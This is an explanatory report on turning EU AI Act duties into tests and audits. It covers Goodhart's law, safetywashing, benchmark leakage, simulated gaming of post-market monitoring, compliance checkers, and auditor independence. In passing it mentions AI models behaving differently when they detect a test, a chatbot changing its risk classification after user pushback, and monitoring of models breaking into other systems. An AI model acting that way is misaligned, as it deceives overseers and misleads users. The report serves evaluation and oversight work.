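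This gives lawyers a part in testing that they often avoid. In half of the mixed bankruptcy teams, the law student took no part in testing. Published guidance can also lack a legal check. *Operationalizing the EU AI Act in Agile Software Development* (2026) turns selected duties into short items for software teams, but acknowledges that the items may simplify or omit legal terms and that no legal experts formally validated them. Having two lawyers do this check is better than having one, since the legal annotators in AIReg-Bench often disagreed.

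**Have two teams translate the duty independently.** Suppose a second team, which hasn't seen the rewording test, reads Article 15(4) as being mainly about breakdowns. It disconnects the language model while the software is processing 1,000 applications. The software records each missing score as zero and rejects 40 people. The same product has now passed one team's test and failed the other's, and the company has to decide whether the article covers both problems. (It does.)

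Agreement between the teams is weaker evidence than disagreement. Several bankruptcy teams independently reached the same wrong conclusion, that people could escape a fraud debt by enrolling in school. Of the teams without a lawyer, only one got the structure right. Its two members disagreed about the text until one of them looked it up. The argument afterwards is therefore the useful part of the exercise, and the company should record how it ended.

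**One way to find what was lost is to list cases that pass the test but break the law, and cases that fail the test but may comply.** A program that rejects everyone passes the rewording test because its recommendations never change. So does software that handles rewording well but fails whenever an employer's database sends dates in an unfamiliar format. If 3% of the recommendations change, but all of them are borderline cases that the software sends to a recruiter anyway, the software fails the test. The company still has a good argument that it complies, because Article 15(4) expressly allows backup and fail-safe plans.

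Escher and colleagues found the teams' mistakes in much this way. They invented debtors with several kinds of debt and checked what advice each tool gave. The hiring company can turn its own list into new tests. It might require a minimum accuracy on the reworded applications, disconnect the model at random moments, and send badly formatted data. It would count a changed recommendation as a failure only if no recruiter reviews the case.

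If time is short, the list of cases is the best place to start, because a lawyer and an engineer can write one in an afternoon and both understand every entry. The evidence for all four checks is indirect, and none can show whether the improved software is "as resilient as possible".

### Whether every duty should become a test

Some legal scholars would leave phrases like that one to judges. In *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argue that legislators wrote many laws assuming that officials would enforce them selectively and use judgement. Someone rushing a patient to hospital may have a good defence for speeding, but a programmer has to foresee every such excuse. Hartzog and colleagues propose that whenever an agency automates one stage of enforcement, it should preserve human judgement at another.

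A test can also change the law it is meant to apply. Fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent, is an open standard that courts apply case by case. *Algorithmic Fair Use*, an article in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, warns that software for recognising fair use could accustom people to its biases and so gradually alter the standard. Similarly, if every vendor of hiring software used a 5% limit for ten years, people might come to treat 5% as the meaning of "appropriate" even though no court had ruled that it was.

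The opposing worry is that duties that can't be tested won't be enforced. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues fear that the accuracy duty will be hard to enforce, and that companies will fall back on superficial comparisons between models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, which favours automation, cites even more pessimistic views, including the claim that nobody can demonstrate a language model's compliance with a given regulatory specification. If that were right, an authority would have equal trouble proving a breach.

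This is the more serious worry for the AI Act. The case for judicial discretion depends on disputes reaching a judge, but most Annex III providers assess themselves, and a rejected applicant who doesn't know that software screened her will never sue. The argument for leniency is also weaker here than in traffic enforcement, because a company that fails its own test before launch can repair the product and try again, while a driver with 498 tickets faces punishment.

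But the warning about fixed numbers still holds, and it is a reason to keep measurements separate from legal judgments. The company can measure how many suitable applicants it rejects without treating 5% as the legal threshold, much as Wachter and colleagues propose for discrimination statistics. It should state beside each result what the test leaves out, and set a date to review the 5% limit so that people don't come to treat it as law out of habit.

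That leaves a small group of duties for which a pass mark would do more harm than good, because the answer depends on facts about individuals that nobody can list in advance. Examples are undue hardship and whether an employer has a good enough reason for a requirement that excludes more women than men. One law student in the bankruptcy experiment refused to put "undue hardship" into code and had the tool send users to a lawyer instead. An evaluator can likewise leave such a duty to human judgement, and use its row in the traceability table to record why it has no test, who will judge it, which cases they will review and how often. Buscemi and colleagues similarly suggest structured expert judgement where no benchmark exists, with a record of why the evaluators chose it. An authority can then check that the review took place and read the reasons, which it couldn't do if the row were missing.

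## Keeping test scores tied to actual risk

A test may capture a duty well when a company writes it but lose its value later. Unlike translation loss, this decline begins when people work to raise the score. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In the better-known later version of Goodhart's law, a measure stops being useful once people aim at it. Both versions are too sweeping, because a measure under pressure may lose a little of its meaning or nearly all of it, depending on how people try to raise the score.

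### Four ways a score and its purpose come apart

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which they call regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart occurs when the best score is partly due to luck. Suppose the hiring company builds 20 versions of its software, all of which really turn away 6% of suitable applicants, and tests each on a different sample of 500. Chance alone will produce results from about 4% to about 8%. The company ships the version with the best result, which seems to be well inside the 5% limit. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable because no measure is exact, but the company can correct for it by testing the chosen version again on new applications.

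In the extremal case, the score tracks its purpose only within the range where that relationship has been observed. Cutting wrongful rejections from 10% to 5% may well help applicants. But the easiest way to reach 0.1% is to pass nearly everyone, and recruiters with thousands of applications to read will start skimming. They will then overlook suitable applicants, and the software's test won't count these as wrongful rejections.

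Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes a measure without changing what it used to indicate. Suppose recruiters who spend longer on each application catch more of the software's mistakes. The company then disables the "reject" button for the first 30 seconds, and the average time per application rises. The careful recruiters read as they did before, and the others wait for the button to work without reading any more closely.

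The adversarial mechanism needs a second party with its own aims. If an authority always tests with the same 500 applications, a vendor can tune its software to them. Employers do something similar when they avoid New York's hiring law by deciding that it doesn't cover their tools. Keeping the test secret would stop the vendor from tuning but wouldn't affect the 30-second wait, so it helps to identify the mechanism before choosing a remedy.

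### A simple model

Express each system's test score as z, the number of standard deviations above the average system, and its actual safety in the same way. If both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) and their correlation is r, then

expected safety = r × z.

With r = 0.6, a system that scores 2 has an expected safety of 1.2 and only about a 7% chance of being less safe than average. If companies put their effort into the test alone and r falls to 0.2, a system with the same score has an expected safety of only 0.4 and a 34% chance of being less safe than average.

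The model assumes that the average system is as safe as before and that z compares a system with its current competitors. It also takes r as given, so it can't predict how far r will fall. A drop from 0.6 to 0.2 is steep, because if the rest of the score is unrelated to safety, its variance has to grow more than thirteenfold. A smaller change is enough if companies take the effort away from safety work.

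Correlation also fails to detect one kind of gaming. If every vendor gains the same five points by practising for the test, the ranking and the correlation stay the same, but weaker systems now clear a fixed pass mark. An authority that uses a fixed pass mark has to monitor the general level of scores as well as their order.

### When the effect is mild or severe

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved that the damage from optimizing a measure depends on the discrepancy between the measure and the goal, and especially on how often that discrepancy is extreme. The discrepancy has a heavy-tailed distribution if very large values are uncommon but still turn up regularly. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended the analysis to discrepancies that are related to the goal, asking what happens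 to the goal as the required score rises.

| Outcome | Effect on the goal | Does the score still rank the systems that pass? |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Rises to its maximum | Yes |
| Benign | Rises to its maximum | Less and less |
| Weak | Stays below some level short of its maximum | Not necessarily |
| Strong | Falls to its minimum | Not necessarily |

If the goal and the discrepancy are both normal, the effect is benign. For a high threshold m, the expected goal is roughly

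m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

where a is the variance of the goal, b the variance of the discrepancy and c their covariance. In standardised units the fraction equals r, so this is the simple model again. (The proof assumes that a is larger than b, which guarantees a positive slope.) A higher pass mark still selects safer systems on average, but among those that pass, the score reveals less and less about which is safest.

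The strong outcome appears in an example where the discrepancy has a heavy tail and tends to be largest when the goal is low. The expected goal then shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(k−1), where m is the threshold and a larger k means a lighter tail. Doubling the threshold cuts expected safety to a quarter when k = 3 and to an eighth when k = 4. The lighter tail reduces expected safety more in this example because of how the discrepancy depends on the goal, so the heaviness of the tail is not enough to predict the harm.

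Leaked answers come close to the bad case. They can raise a product's score from 60% to 100% whatever its quality, and the vendors with the worst products gain the most from using them. Ordinary differences in tuning behave more like normal noise. The comparison is loose, since real scores stop at 100% and the mathematics doesn't model an opponent who reacts to the rules. It still supports a rule of thumb that if one vendor reports a 0.1% rejection rate and its competitors report 4% to 7%, the authority should check for a leak before accepting the result.

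### Safety scores that track capability

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether safety benchmarks mostly measure a model's general capability. It combined 26 chat models' results on 12 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, which captured about 71% of the variation between models. It then compared how the models ranked on that score with how they ranked on each safety benchmark, scored so that higher meant safer.

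| Benchmark | Subject | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% |
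| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. A developer can therefore train a larger model and advertise its higher ETHICS score as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. They found that developers, including Google DeepMind, had cited the easy half of a bias benchmark as a safety result, although the benchmark's designers had included that half only as a comparison.

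Accuracy under Article 15 is a capability, so an accuracy test should correlate highly with general capability. But when a company offers such a score as evidence on some other duty, the buyer learns little that a general leaderboard wouldn't show. A low correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark is good. The negative correlation for sycophancy matters most to a buyer, because anyone who assumed that the more capable model was also safer would have chosen badly.

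The formula used to measure a property can matter as much as the property itself. On the same exam questions, the Brier score, a common measure of calibration, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while root mean squared calibration error, another common measure, had only a 20.1% correlation. COMPL-AI's calibration measure is closely related to the second, so it probably provides information that accuracy doesn't.

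Later work complicates the picture. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what agents did and labels each as safe or unsafe. The headline metric is F1. If a share π of the records is unsafe, a program that answers "unsafe" every time scores

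F1 = 2π / (1 + π)

which is 0.690 for R-Judge, where π is 0.527. Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree.

The models also rank differently across the benchmarks. The small model Llama-3.1-8B came first of 18 on AgentHarm, which tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks, but last at recognising harmless records in R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may look safe because it is incompetent. This is the reverse of safetywashing, where greater capability is presented as greater safety.

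Some safety scores do seem to contain information separate from general capability. After adjusting for general knowledge, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and another test of whether models comply with harmful requests. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, reports that safety training reduced agents' vulnerability more than growth in capability alone would predict. But the outside measures in Wang's study were also tests, not estimates of harm in actual use. Small samples can also mislead. Two of the benchmarks seemed to show a trade-off across seven models (a correlation of −0.64), but it disappeared across 18 (0.02).

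### Test questions in the training data

SWE-bench Verified shows that a good benchmark can become less useful over time. It consists of 500 real programming problems from 12 open-source projects, and a model passes a problem if its code passes the project's own tests. OpenAI helped create it in August 2024 by having engineers remove faulty problems from an older set. In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it and advised other developers to do the same (*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*, 2026).

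One reason was leakage. The problems and their solutions are public, so they end up in training data even if nobody cheats. OpenAI had one model question three others, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the human solution or exact details of the problem for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, it used information from a project's release notes in its written reasoning to fill in a setting that the problem never mentioned.

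The other reason was faulty grading. Engineers audited 138 problems that an earlier model had often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the whole benchmark. Many tests rejected correct code, for example because it didn't use a function name that the problem hadn't given. If nobody could solve the flawed problems honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, and the best published result had already reached 80.9%. The last few points may have depended largely on which models had been exposed to the answers. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from the research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", though the group had earlier estimated an error rate of only 5–10%.

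*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reviews about 100 publications on the limits of AI benchmarks and reports repeated findings of weaknesses in well-regarded ones. Models can also behave differently when they detect a test, so even their answers to questions they have never seen may not predict their behaviour in use.

A similar problem occurs in compliance work when a system produces the right form without the content. *Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) tested a language model on invented banking cases, with a written policy on when to refer a case to a person. In 27% of its referrals, the model gave no usable reason, writing something like "further review is needed". Counting referrals alone would have missed this failure. Adding fixed rules outside the model cut the share to 7%, but the rules' template explanations received full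 marks by design, and the model's own explanations were no better than before. The 27% is also based on few referrals, so it is stronger evidence that the failure occurs than of how often it occurs.

### A simulation of companies that game monitoring

Under Article 72 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems have to keep documenting and analysing how their systems behave in real use. This is known as post-market monitoring. The provider collects the data, which gives it chances to shape them. Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring*, simulated this over 12 rounds of reporting. In each round, the company reports a result and the number of cases behind it. In some rounds an auditor compares the report with the true value and flags any gap larger than

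1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the reported result and n the number of cases. Near p = 50%, the auditor tolerates a gap of 3.1 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 9.8 points with 100.

The simulated company could follow one of five strategies:

- Drift: always report five points too high.
- Cherry-pick: calculate the result in five defensible ways and report the best.
- Delay: report the result from two rounds ago.
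- Attrition: when the true result is poor, report on only 100 cases instead of 1,000 and add five points.
- Off-audit drift: report honestly when an audit is due and five points too high otherwise.

The auditor followed one of five rules: audit once; audit every third round; audit four random rounds announced in advance; audit every third round and reject any report on fewer than 500 cases; or start with two scheduled audits and switch to auditing every round after seeing a gap above four points. The table gives the average number of rounds before the auditor flagged the company, counting a run without detection as 12.

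| Strategy | Once | Every third round | Random, announced | Minimum sample | Escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | 5.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Cherry-pick | 5.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 4.4 |
| Delay | 10.1 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.4 | 8.7 |
| Attrition | Never | Never | Never | 2.0 | Never |
| Off-audit drift | Never | Never | Never | Never | Never |

The runs behind the attrition row started with a true result of 30% so that the strategy was active throughout. More frequent audits wouldn't have caught attrition, because the small sample widens the tolerance enough to hide the five points. The minimum sample catches it at the first audit. Catching off-audit drift depends on keeping the audit dates secret. When the auditor kept the four random dates private, it caught a company that always exaggerated after 1.3 rounds on average and one that guessed the dates after 2.1, and it caught both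 in every run. A company that guesses four dates out of 12 has a 1 in 495 chance of getting all four right.

Strict auditing also flags some honest companies. Because of ordinary sampling noise, four audits flagged an honest company at least once in 17–20% of runs. A stricter statistical standard cut this to at most 6.5%, but detecting cherry-picking under the every-third-round rule then took 4.2 rounds instead of 2.7. Honest companies with fewer than 500 cases also have every report rejected because they can't meet the minimum sample size.

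Burnat and Davidson say the simulation doesn't estimate how common any of these strategies is. They also chose values that make the strategies work. If the company couldn't go below 500 cases, the tolerance would be about 4.4 points and attrition would fail. The simulated auditor also has a large advantage over a real one because it knows the true result. The simulation does establish which audit rules can't catch which strategies, even with this advantage.

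### Remedies and their costs

**Secret or rotating tests** deal with leaks and tuning to known questions. OpenAI recommends privately written tests for this reason but concedes that they take a lot of resources. Secrecy also makes bad questions harder to find. Engineers found the faults in SWE-bench Verified because they could read it, whereas a vendor that fails a secret test can't show that the grading was wrong. Publishing each set of questions after its last use would help. Rotation makes results harder to compare, because a better score this year may only mean easier questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, suggests pairing fixed benchmarks with refreshed and adversarial ones, which keeps some comparability but means paying for both.

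Another remedy is to set a separate threshold for each of several metrics. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes this for five dimensions, including risk, control and auditability, so an excellent result on one can't make up for a failure on another. For safety-critical uses, the lower end of each confidence range must also meet the threshold. Requiring a pass on every dimension means more good systems will wrongly fail. A good system with a 95% chance of passing each of five independent tests passes all five only 77% of the time.

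*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) finds that companies can game a rule requiring a minimum accuracy for every group by choosing between models at random. Suppose the minimum is 90%, one model is right about 96% of men and 84% of women, and another has the reverse figures. Both fail, but a company that picks between them at random for each applicant averages 90% accuracy for both groups and passes. A rule strict enough to exclude such mixtures would also exclude some systems that comply.

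Unannounced audits are the obvious way to counter off-audit drift, and the simulation provides some evidence that they work. They require staff who can arrive at any time and a company that keeps its records ready, and they achieve little if the auditor can see only what the company chooses to show. Changing the rules whenever companies adapt may achieve less. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026), a study of machine-readable regulation, found that ordinary adaptive regulation lowered consumer harm only from 0.202 to 0.194 and had a small, unstable effect on how close firms moved to the legal limit.

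The most direct check is to compare test scores with what happens in use. Incident reports alone are a poor guide, since rejected applicants rarely know that anything went wrong, and a company that looks harder will find more incidents than a careless one. The hiring company therefore needs to review a sample of its own rejections. Suppose the software passes 2,000 of 10,000 applicants, and recruiters consider 1,760 of those suitable. They then review 500 randomly chosen rejections and find 15 suitable people, or 3%. Across all 8,000 rejections, 3% is 240 people, so the software turned away 240 of about 2,000 suitable applicants, or 12%. Allowing for sampling error, the figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 18%, so even the low end is above the 5% limit. At five minutes per applicant, the review takes about 42 hours. Someone outside the product team should draw the sample, or the company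 could fall into the attrition strategy unintentionally.

### Whether a poor metric is better than none

Defenders of testing can reply that the alternative is usually taking a company's word for its system's safety. Manheim (2020) catalogues the failures of metrics in *Building Less Flawed Metrics* but still considers metrics useful and blames the failures on naive application. The simple model partly supports this defense. A safety claim that nobody can check has no predictive value, but a score of 2 predicts better than average safety even at r = 0.2.

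The argument fails if the test makes systems less safe. Suppose companies move so much effort from safety to test preparation that average safety falls by 0.5. A system that scores 2 then has an expected safety of 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on the old scale, so even a top-scoring system is expected to be slightly less safe than the average system was before testing began. A weak test can also do harm by replacing a better check, for instance if customers stop reviewing rejections because the software has passed.

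To settle this for hiring software, researchers would need each product's test score and its rate of wrongful rejections in use, both from before and after the score became a condition of sale. They would have to measure wrongful rejections by random review, in the same way for every vendor. To distinguish a correlation of 0.6 from one of 0.2 with the usual statistical confidence, they would need roughly 70 products in each period. They should include products that fail the test, because the correlation among high scorers can be close to zero even when the test works well. They would also have to compare the average rate of wrongful rejections in the two periods, since the correlation could hold steady even if wrongful rejections became more common across all products.

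The high-risk duties for hiring software start to apply in December 2027, which leaves about a year to collect baseline figures. If the correlation is still clearly positive afterwards, even if weak, and wrongful rejections haven't increased, the test is worth keeping. If wrongful rejections have increased, the money would be better spent on random reviews.

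## Choosing compliance tools, test services and auditors

A hiring-software company with thirty employees will probably want to pay someone else to do part of this work. The internal-control route doesn't require that, so a purchase is worth only as much as the evidence it adds. Vendors sell at least five kinds of product as help with AI compliance, and a good result from each proves something different.

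| Kind of offer | What goes in | What comes out | What a good result proves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The company's own answers | A risk class and a list of duties | Those answers lead to that class, on the tool's reading of the law |
| Governance platform | Policies, records and test reports | A list of controls and gaps, matched to several laws | Someone recorded the controls as being in place |
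| Technical test suite | A model or system, and test data | Scores | The system behaved that way on those tests |
| Management-system certification | Procedures, interviews and sample records | A certificate | The company manages its AI work in an orderly way |
| Independent audit | Non-public evidence and agreed criteria | A reasoned opinion | Whatever the auditor's access and scope allow |

Organisations including the European Commission, the non-profit Future of Life Institute and the TÜV companies, a family of German testing and certification firms, offer free questionnaires. Credo AI, OneTrust and IBM sell governance platforms, mainly attractive because one control can count towards several laws. A company that sells in New York and Paris, for example, records its bias tests only once. But the laws can require different things of the same record. New York's audit covers sex, race and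 ethnicity, while EU law also prohibits employment discrimination by age and disability. If the platform marks "bias testing" as complete for both places because of the New York audit, it wrongly shows the bias requirements in Article 10 of the EU AI Act as met.

The test suites include COMPL-AI and the evaluations that LatticeFlow AI sells. Singapore's government released AI Verify as open-source software in 2023. It combines technical tests of fairness, explainability and robustness with a process checklist, and companies can run it on their own systems. Its developers don't promise that a tested system is free of risk or bias. They didn't base it on the AI Act, so a European user has to decide which tests apply to which article.

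TÜV SÜD, BSI and Schellman certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems. Some newer offers combine two kinds of evidence. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) describes one from the AICPA (the US accountants' association) and the company AIUC. It pairs SOC 2, an established examination of a service company's controls, with quarterly technical tests of AI agents.

The hiring company does not need any of these to learn that its product is high-risk, because Annex III lists hiring. It would probably get the most value from paying outside recruiters to draw and judge the random sample of rejections, since that produces new evidence about what happens to applicants.

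### What the compliance checkers cover

The most detailed outside evidence on such products concerns the free checkers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* found 45 of them in September 2025 and examined 12: eight questionnaires, two chatbots and two technical tools, one of which was COMPL-AI. It then tested the eight questionnaires on six invented cases, including software that reads employees' emotions, a spam filter and a tool for screening CVs, and collected the 48 resulting reports.

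| Provision | All 12 checkers | The 8 questionnaires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5, prohibited practices | 10 | 8 |
| Article 6, high-risk classification | 10 | 8 |
| Article 50, transparency | 9 | 6 |
| Article 16, duties of providers | 6 | 4 |
| Articles 9, 10, 11, 13 and 14 (each) | 5 | 1 |
| Article 12, record-keeping | 4 | 1 |
| Article 15, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 4 | 0 |
| Article 27, assessment of effects on fundamental rights | 3 | 1 |

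None of the questionnaires covers Article 15, and only the one from ARQNXS covers any of Articles 9 to 14. The two chatbots cover all seven articles, but their answers can depend on how the user phrases the question. The researchers acknowledge that a tool offered only for classifying systems has nothing more to do once it returns "high-risk".

They also measured how vague the reports were. On average, 65% of the sentences in a report contained a hedge, such as "may" or "likely". That figure somewhat overstates the problem, because the software searched for 213 cues, including conjunctions, and legal prose often states conditions. Still, some hedges are hard to excuse. One report for the provider of a general-purpose model stated that the high-risk obligations "may apply directly or indirectly", without indicating how to find out whether they did.

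The reports were fairly good at naming duties but poor at explaining how to meet them. Of the 220 sentences in the reports with words such as "must", "should" or "need", 168 (76%) gave the user nothing specific to do. Most of those 168 stated a duty instead. If stated duties count as guidance, the share of sentences without guidance drops to 15%.

### One CV-screening tool, eight reports

The CV-screening case is similar to the hiring company's own product, and the user is its provider. All eight questionnaires produce a risk level and a list of obligations, but what a reader could do with the reports varies considerably.

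| Questionnaire | Sentences with a hedge | "Must", "should" or "need" sentences with no concrete step | Asks for the user's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 50% | 83% | Yes |
| TRAIL ML | 80% | 100% | Yes |
| TÜV Risk Navigator | 20% | No such sentences | Yes |
| Statworx | 75% | 100% | No |
| European DIGITAL SME Alliance | 30% | 25% | No |
| European Commission | 42% | 100% | Yes |
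| ARQNXS | 66% | 59% | No |
| Symmetry Compliance | 33% | 75% | Yes |

The TÜV report is the most definite, but it has no sentence stating what the company must do. Most of the text in TÜV's reports explains the legal reasons for the classification. The DIGITAL SME Alliance's report is the best on concrete steps, but its questionnaire has no question about whether the user is a provider or a deployer. The company and an employer that buys its software could therefore give the same answers and get the same advice, although they have different duties under the Act. The individual percentages are rough, because the reports average fewer than five "must", "should" or "need" sentences each.

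Hedging averaged 49% for CV screening, the lowest of any case, probably because the Act names recruitment explicitly. Answers about less obvious products are likely to be vaguer. The researchers scored wording and coverage, not whether each classification was right, so a low hedge rate is no evidence that a report is correct.

None of the 12 tools visibly checked whether a user's answers were complete or consistent. TÜV's questionnaire treated any "real-time biometric identification" as prohibited, whereas TRAIL ML's asked about remote identification in public places for law enforcement, which is much closer to Article 5. One chatbot classified a system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, but correctly classified the same system as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, it changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a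 company that wants a lower risk class could object in the same way and save only the last answer.

The researchers warn that relying on these tools may create a false sense of compliance. They inferred this from what the reports contain and didn't follow any companies to see whether it happens, but the warning is plausible. The Future of Life Institute's checker had an estimated 344,000 visits in May 2026, and some tools add a compliance score based only on the user's own answers, so the hiring company could get a high score without testing its software on any applicants.

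The study has its own limits. Two people did the annotation and settled their differences by discussion, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed. One of them works for a large testing and certification company that the paper doesn't name, and one of the tools comes from TÜV, which is in the same business. The tools may also have changed since the researchers inspected them. The full set of reports is public, so a buyer can read all eight on CV screening before choosing a tool.

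### What an auditor needs

An audit can provide information that no questionnaire can, but only under certain conditions. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) sets out these conditions for audits of the developers of the most capable models. It defines such an audit as third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep and secure access to non-public information.

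Access comes first because everything else depends on it. Under one proposal, auditors could, depending on the audit's scope, interview staff and examine the model's internals, how the company trained it and used its computing power, and records of the company's decisions. Companies worry about leaks, so part of the audit team might read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. Today developers usually grant access through individual contracts that outsiders can't see, and they can strongly influence the audit's timing, scope and publication.

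For the hiring software, the equivalent is access to the full log of rejections, so the auditor can draw the sample. The auditor would also want to see the dated decision on the 5% limit and talk to the recruiters who use the software. Even then, the company can't show the auditor the inside of a language model it bought from someone else, so the auditor has to state in the opinion what they assume about that model.

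Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit supports. At the first, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about particular systems. At the second, auditors get more non-public information and look at the whole company. At the fourth, they could rule out significant deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. An audit today therefore can't rule out that a determined company misled the auditor, and readers may assume the audit established more than it did if the report doesn't state its level.

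The third condition is agreed criteria. Brundage and colleagues would have auditors compare a company's conduct with its own policies, applicable regulation and industry best practice. They also want auditors to be able to define the metrics themselves, because an auditor who only confirms the company's chosen metric will miss whatever that metric misses. This conflicts somewhat with the need to fix criteria in advance. A workable compromise is to agree on the question beforehand (for example, whether the software wrongly rejects more than 5% of suitable applicants) and let the auditor choose the sample and the method.

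Audits also go out of date. The paper recommends that findings list the conditions under which they hold and lapse when those conditions fail. In the hiring company's case, the opinion would lapse when its supplier replaces the language model, even if the certificate has two years left.

Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI and would gain from more demand for audits. That is a reason to look for cheaper alternatives before accepting its whole programme, but it doesn't weaken the paper's account of what an auditor needs to see.

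### When the client pays

In most of these arrangements, the company under review chooses and pays the reviewer. An auditor who depends on repeat business has a reason to soften bad findings, or to accept a scope that avoids them. Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman and so has a commercial interest in the subject, gives the example of a firm that reviews controls it helped design. The firm may sincerely believe its favourable report, but its review is not independent.

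A company can benefit from choosing its auditor even when every auditor is honest. Suppose 30% of competent firms would give a weak product a favourable opinion because they judge borderline evidence differently. A company that hires one firm at random has a 30% chance of a favourable opinion. If it consults five firms privately and publishes only the most favourable opinion, the chance rises to 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, assuming the firms judge independently.

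Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards:

- Auditors and companies must disclose their financial relationships.
- Standard terms of engagement stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.
- People wait for a cooling-off period before moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction.
- A supervisory body accredits auditors and can revoke their accreditation, much as the US oversees the auditors of public companies.

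They also call for urgent work on payment models that make auditors less dependent on their clients. For instance, companies could pay into a common fund, and a regulator or insurer could assign the auditor. This would address both problems, though the assigned auditor might know less about the product. Disclosure is the easiest safeguard to introduce and probably the weakest, because readers who learn of a conflict still can't tell how much it affected the findings.

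The AI Act contains some of these safeguards for notified bodies. Article 31 requires them to be independent of the provider and forbids consultancy that could compromise their judgement. Annex VII requires a provider to declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another body, and Article 45 requires the bodies to tell one another which approvals they have refused. The provider still chooses and pays the body, but shopping around is much harder than in a voluntary audit.

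A well-known company does not necessarily have this status. A corporate group may offer a free questionnaire, certify management systems and act as a notified body under medical device law, but none of these activities entitles it to issue certificates under the AI Act. The place to check is the list of designated bodies, which the Commission must publish with the activities each may carry out.

Notified bodies' capacity matters most to providers of biometric systems, who need a notified body as long as harmonised standards are missing. The national authorities that designate these bodies have been running late. If an assessment takes nine months, a provider that wants its certificate by 2 December 2027 has to apply by early March 2027, before most of the standards are likely to be available. The provider should ask notified bodies now when they could start.

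### The auditors six US companies have agreed to hire

On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed a two-page accord with President Trump. The accord sets out four layers of oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company runs controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks those controls, an independent external "auditor or evaluator" assesses whether they work, and a committee of independent board members receives the reports.

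The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody announced a way to enforce it, as Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports. It also had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed on some with the administration. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

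- By 31 December 2026, each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces a timetable for its technical controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls, and aims to have held a meeting of the board committee.

The auditors are therefore due a month before the standards they will presumably audit against. An auditor could use that month to criticise the draft standards, but it could also end up helping to write them, which would put it in the position Desai describes. Stan adds that the auditors have no set finish date.

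Their task isn't entirely clear either. Under the accord, the outsider assesses whether the company's controls work. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies will form a team and hire an auditor "to monitor model safety". These are different jobs, because an auditor who monitors the models every day becomes one of the controls, and someone else should then assess how well the monitoring works.

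In both versions, the companies write the controls. Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess them, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Suppose one company's standard is to detect 99% of its models' attempts to reach outside systems, and another's is to review such attempts every quarter. Both could receive a clean report, and a reader who saw only the conclusions would think the companies were equally safe.

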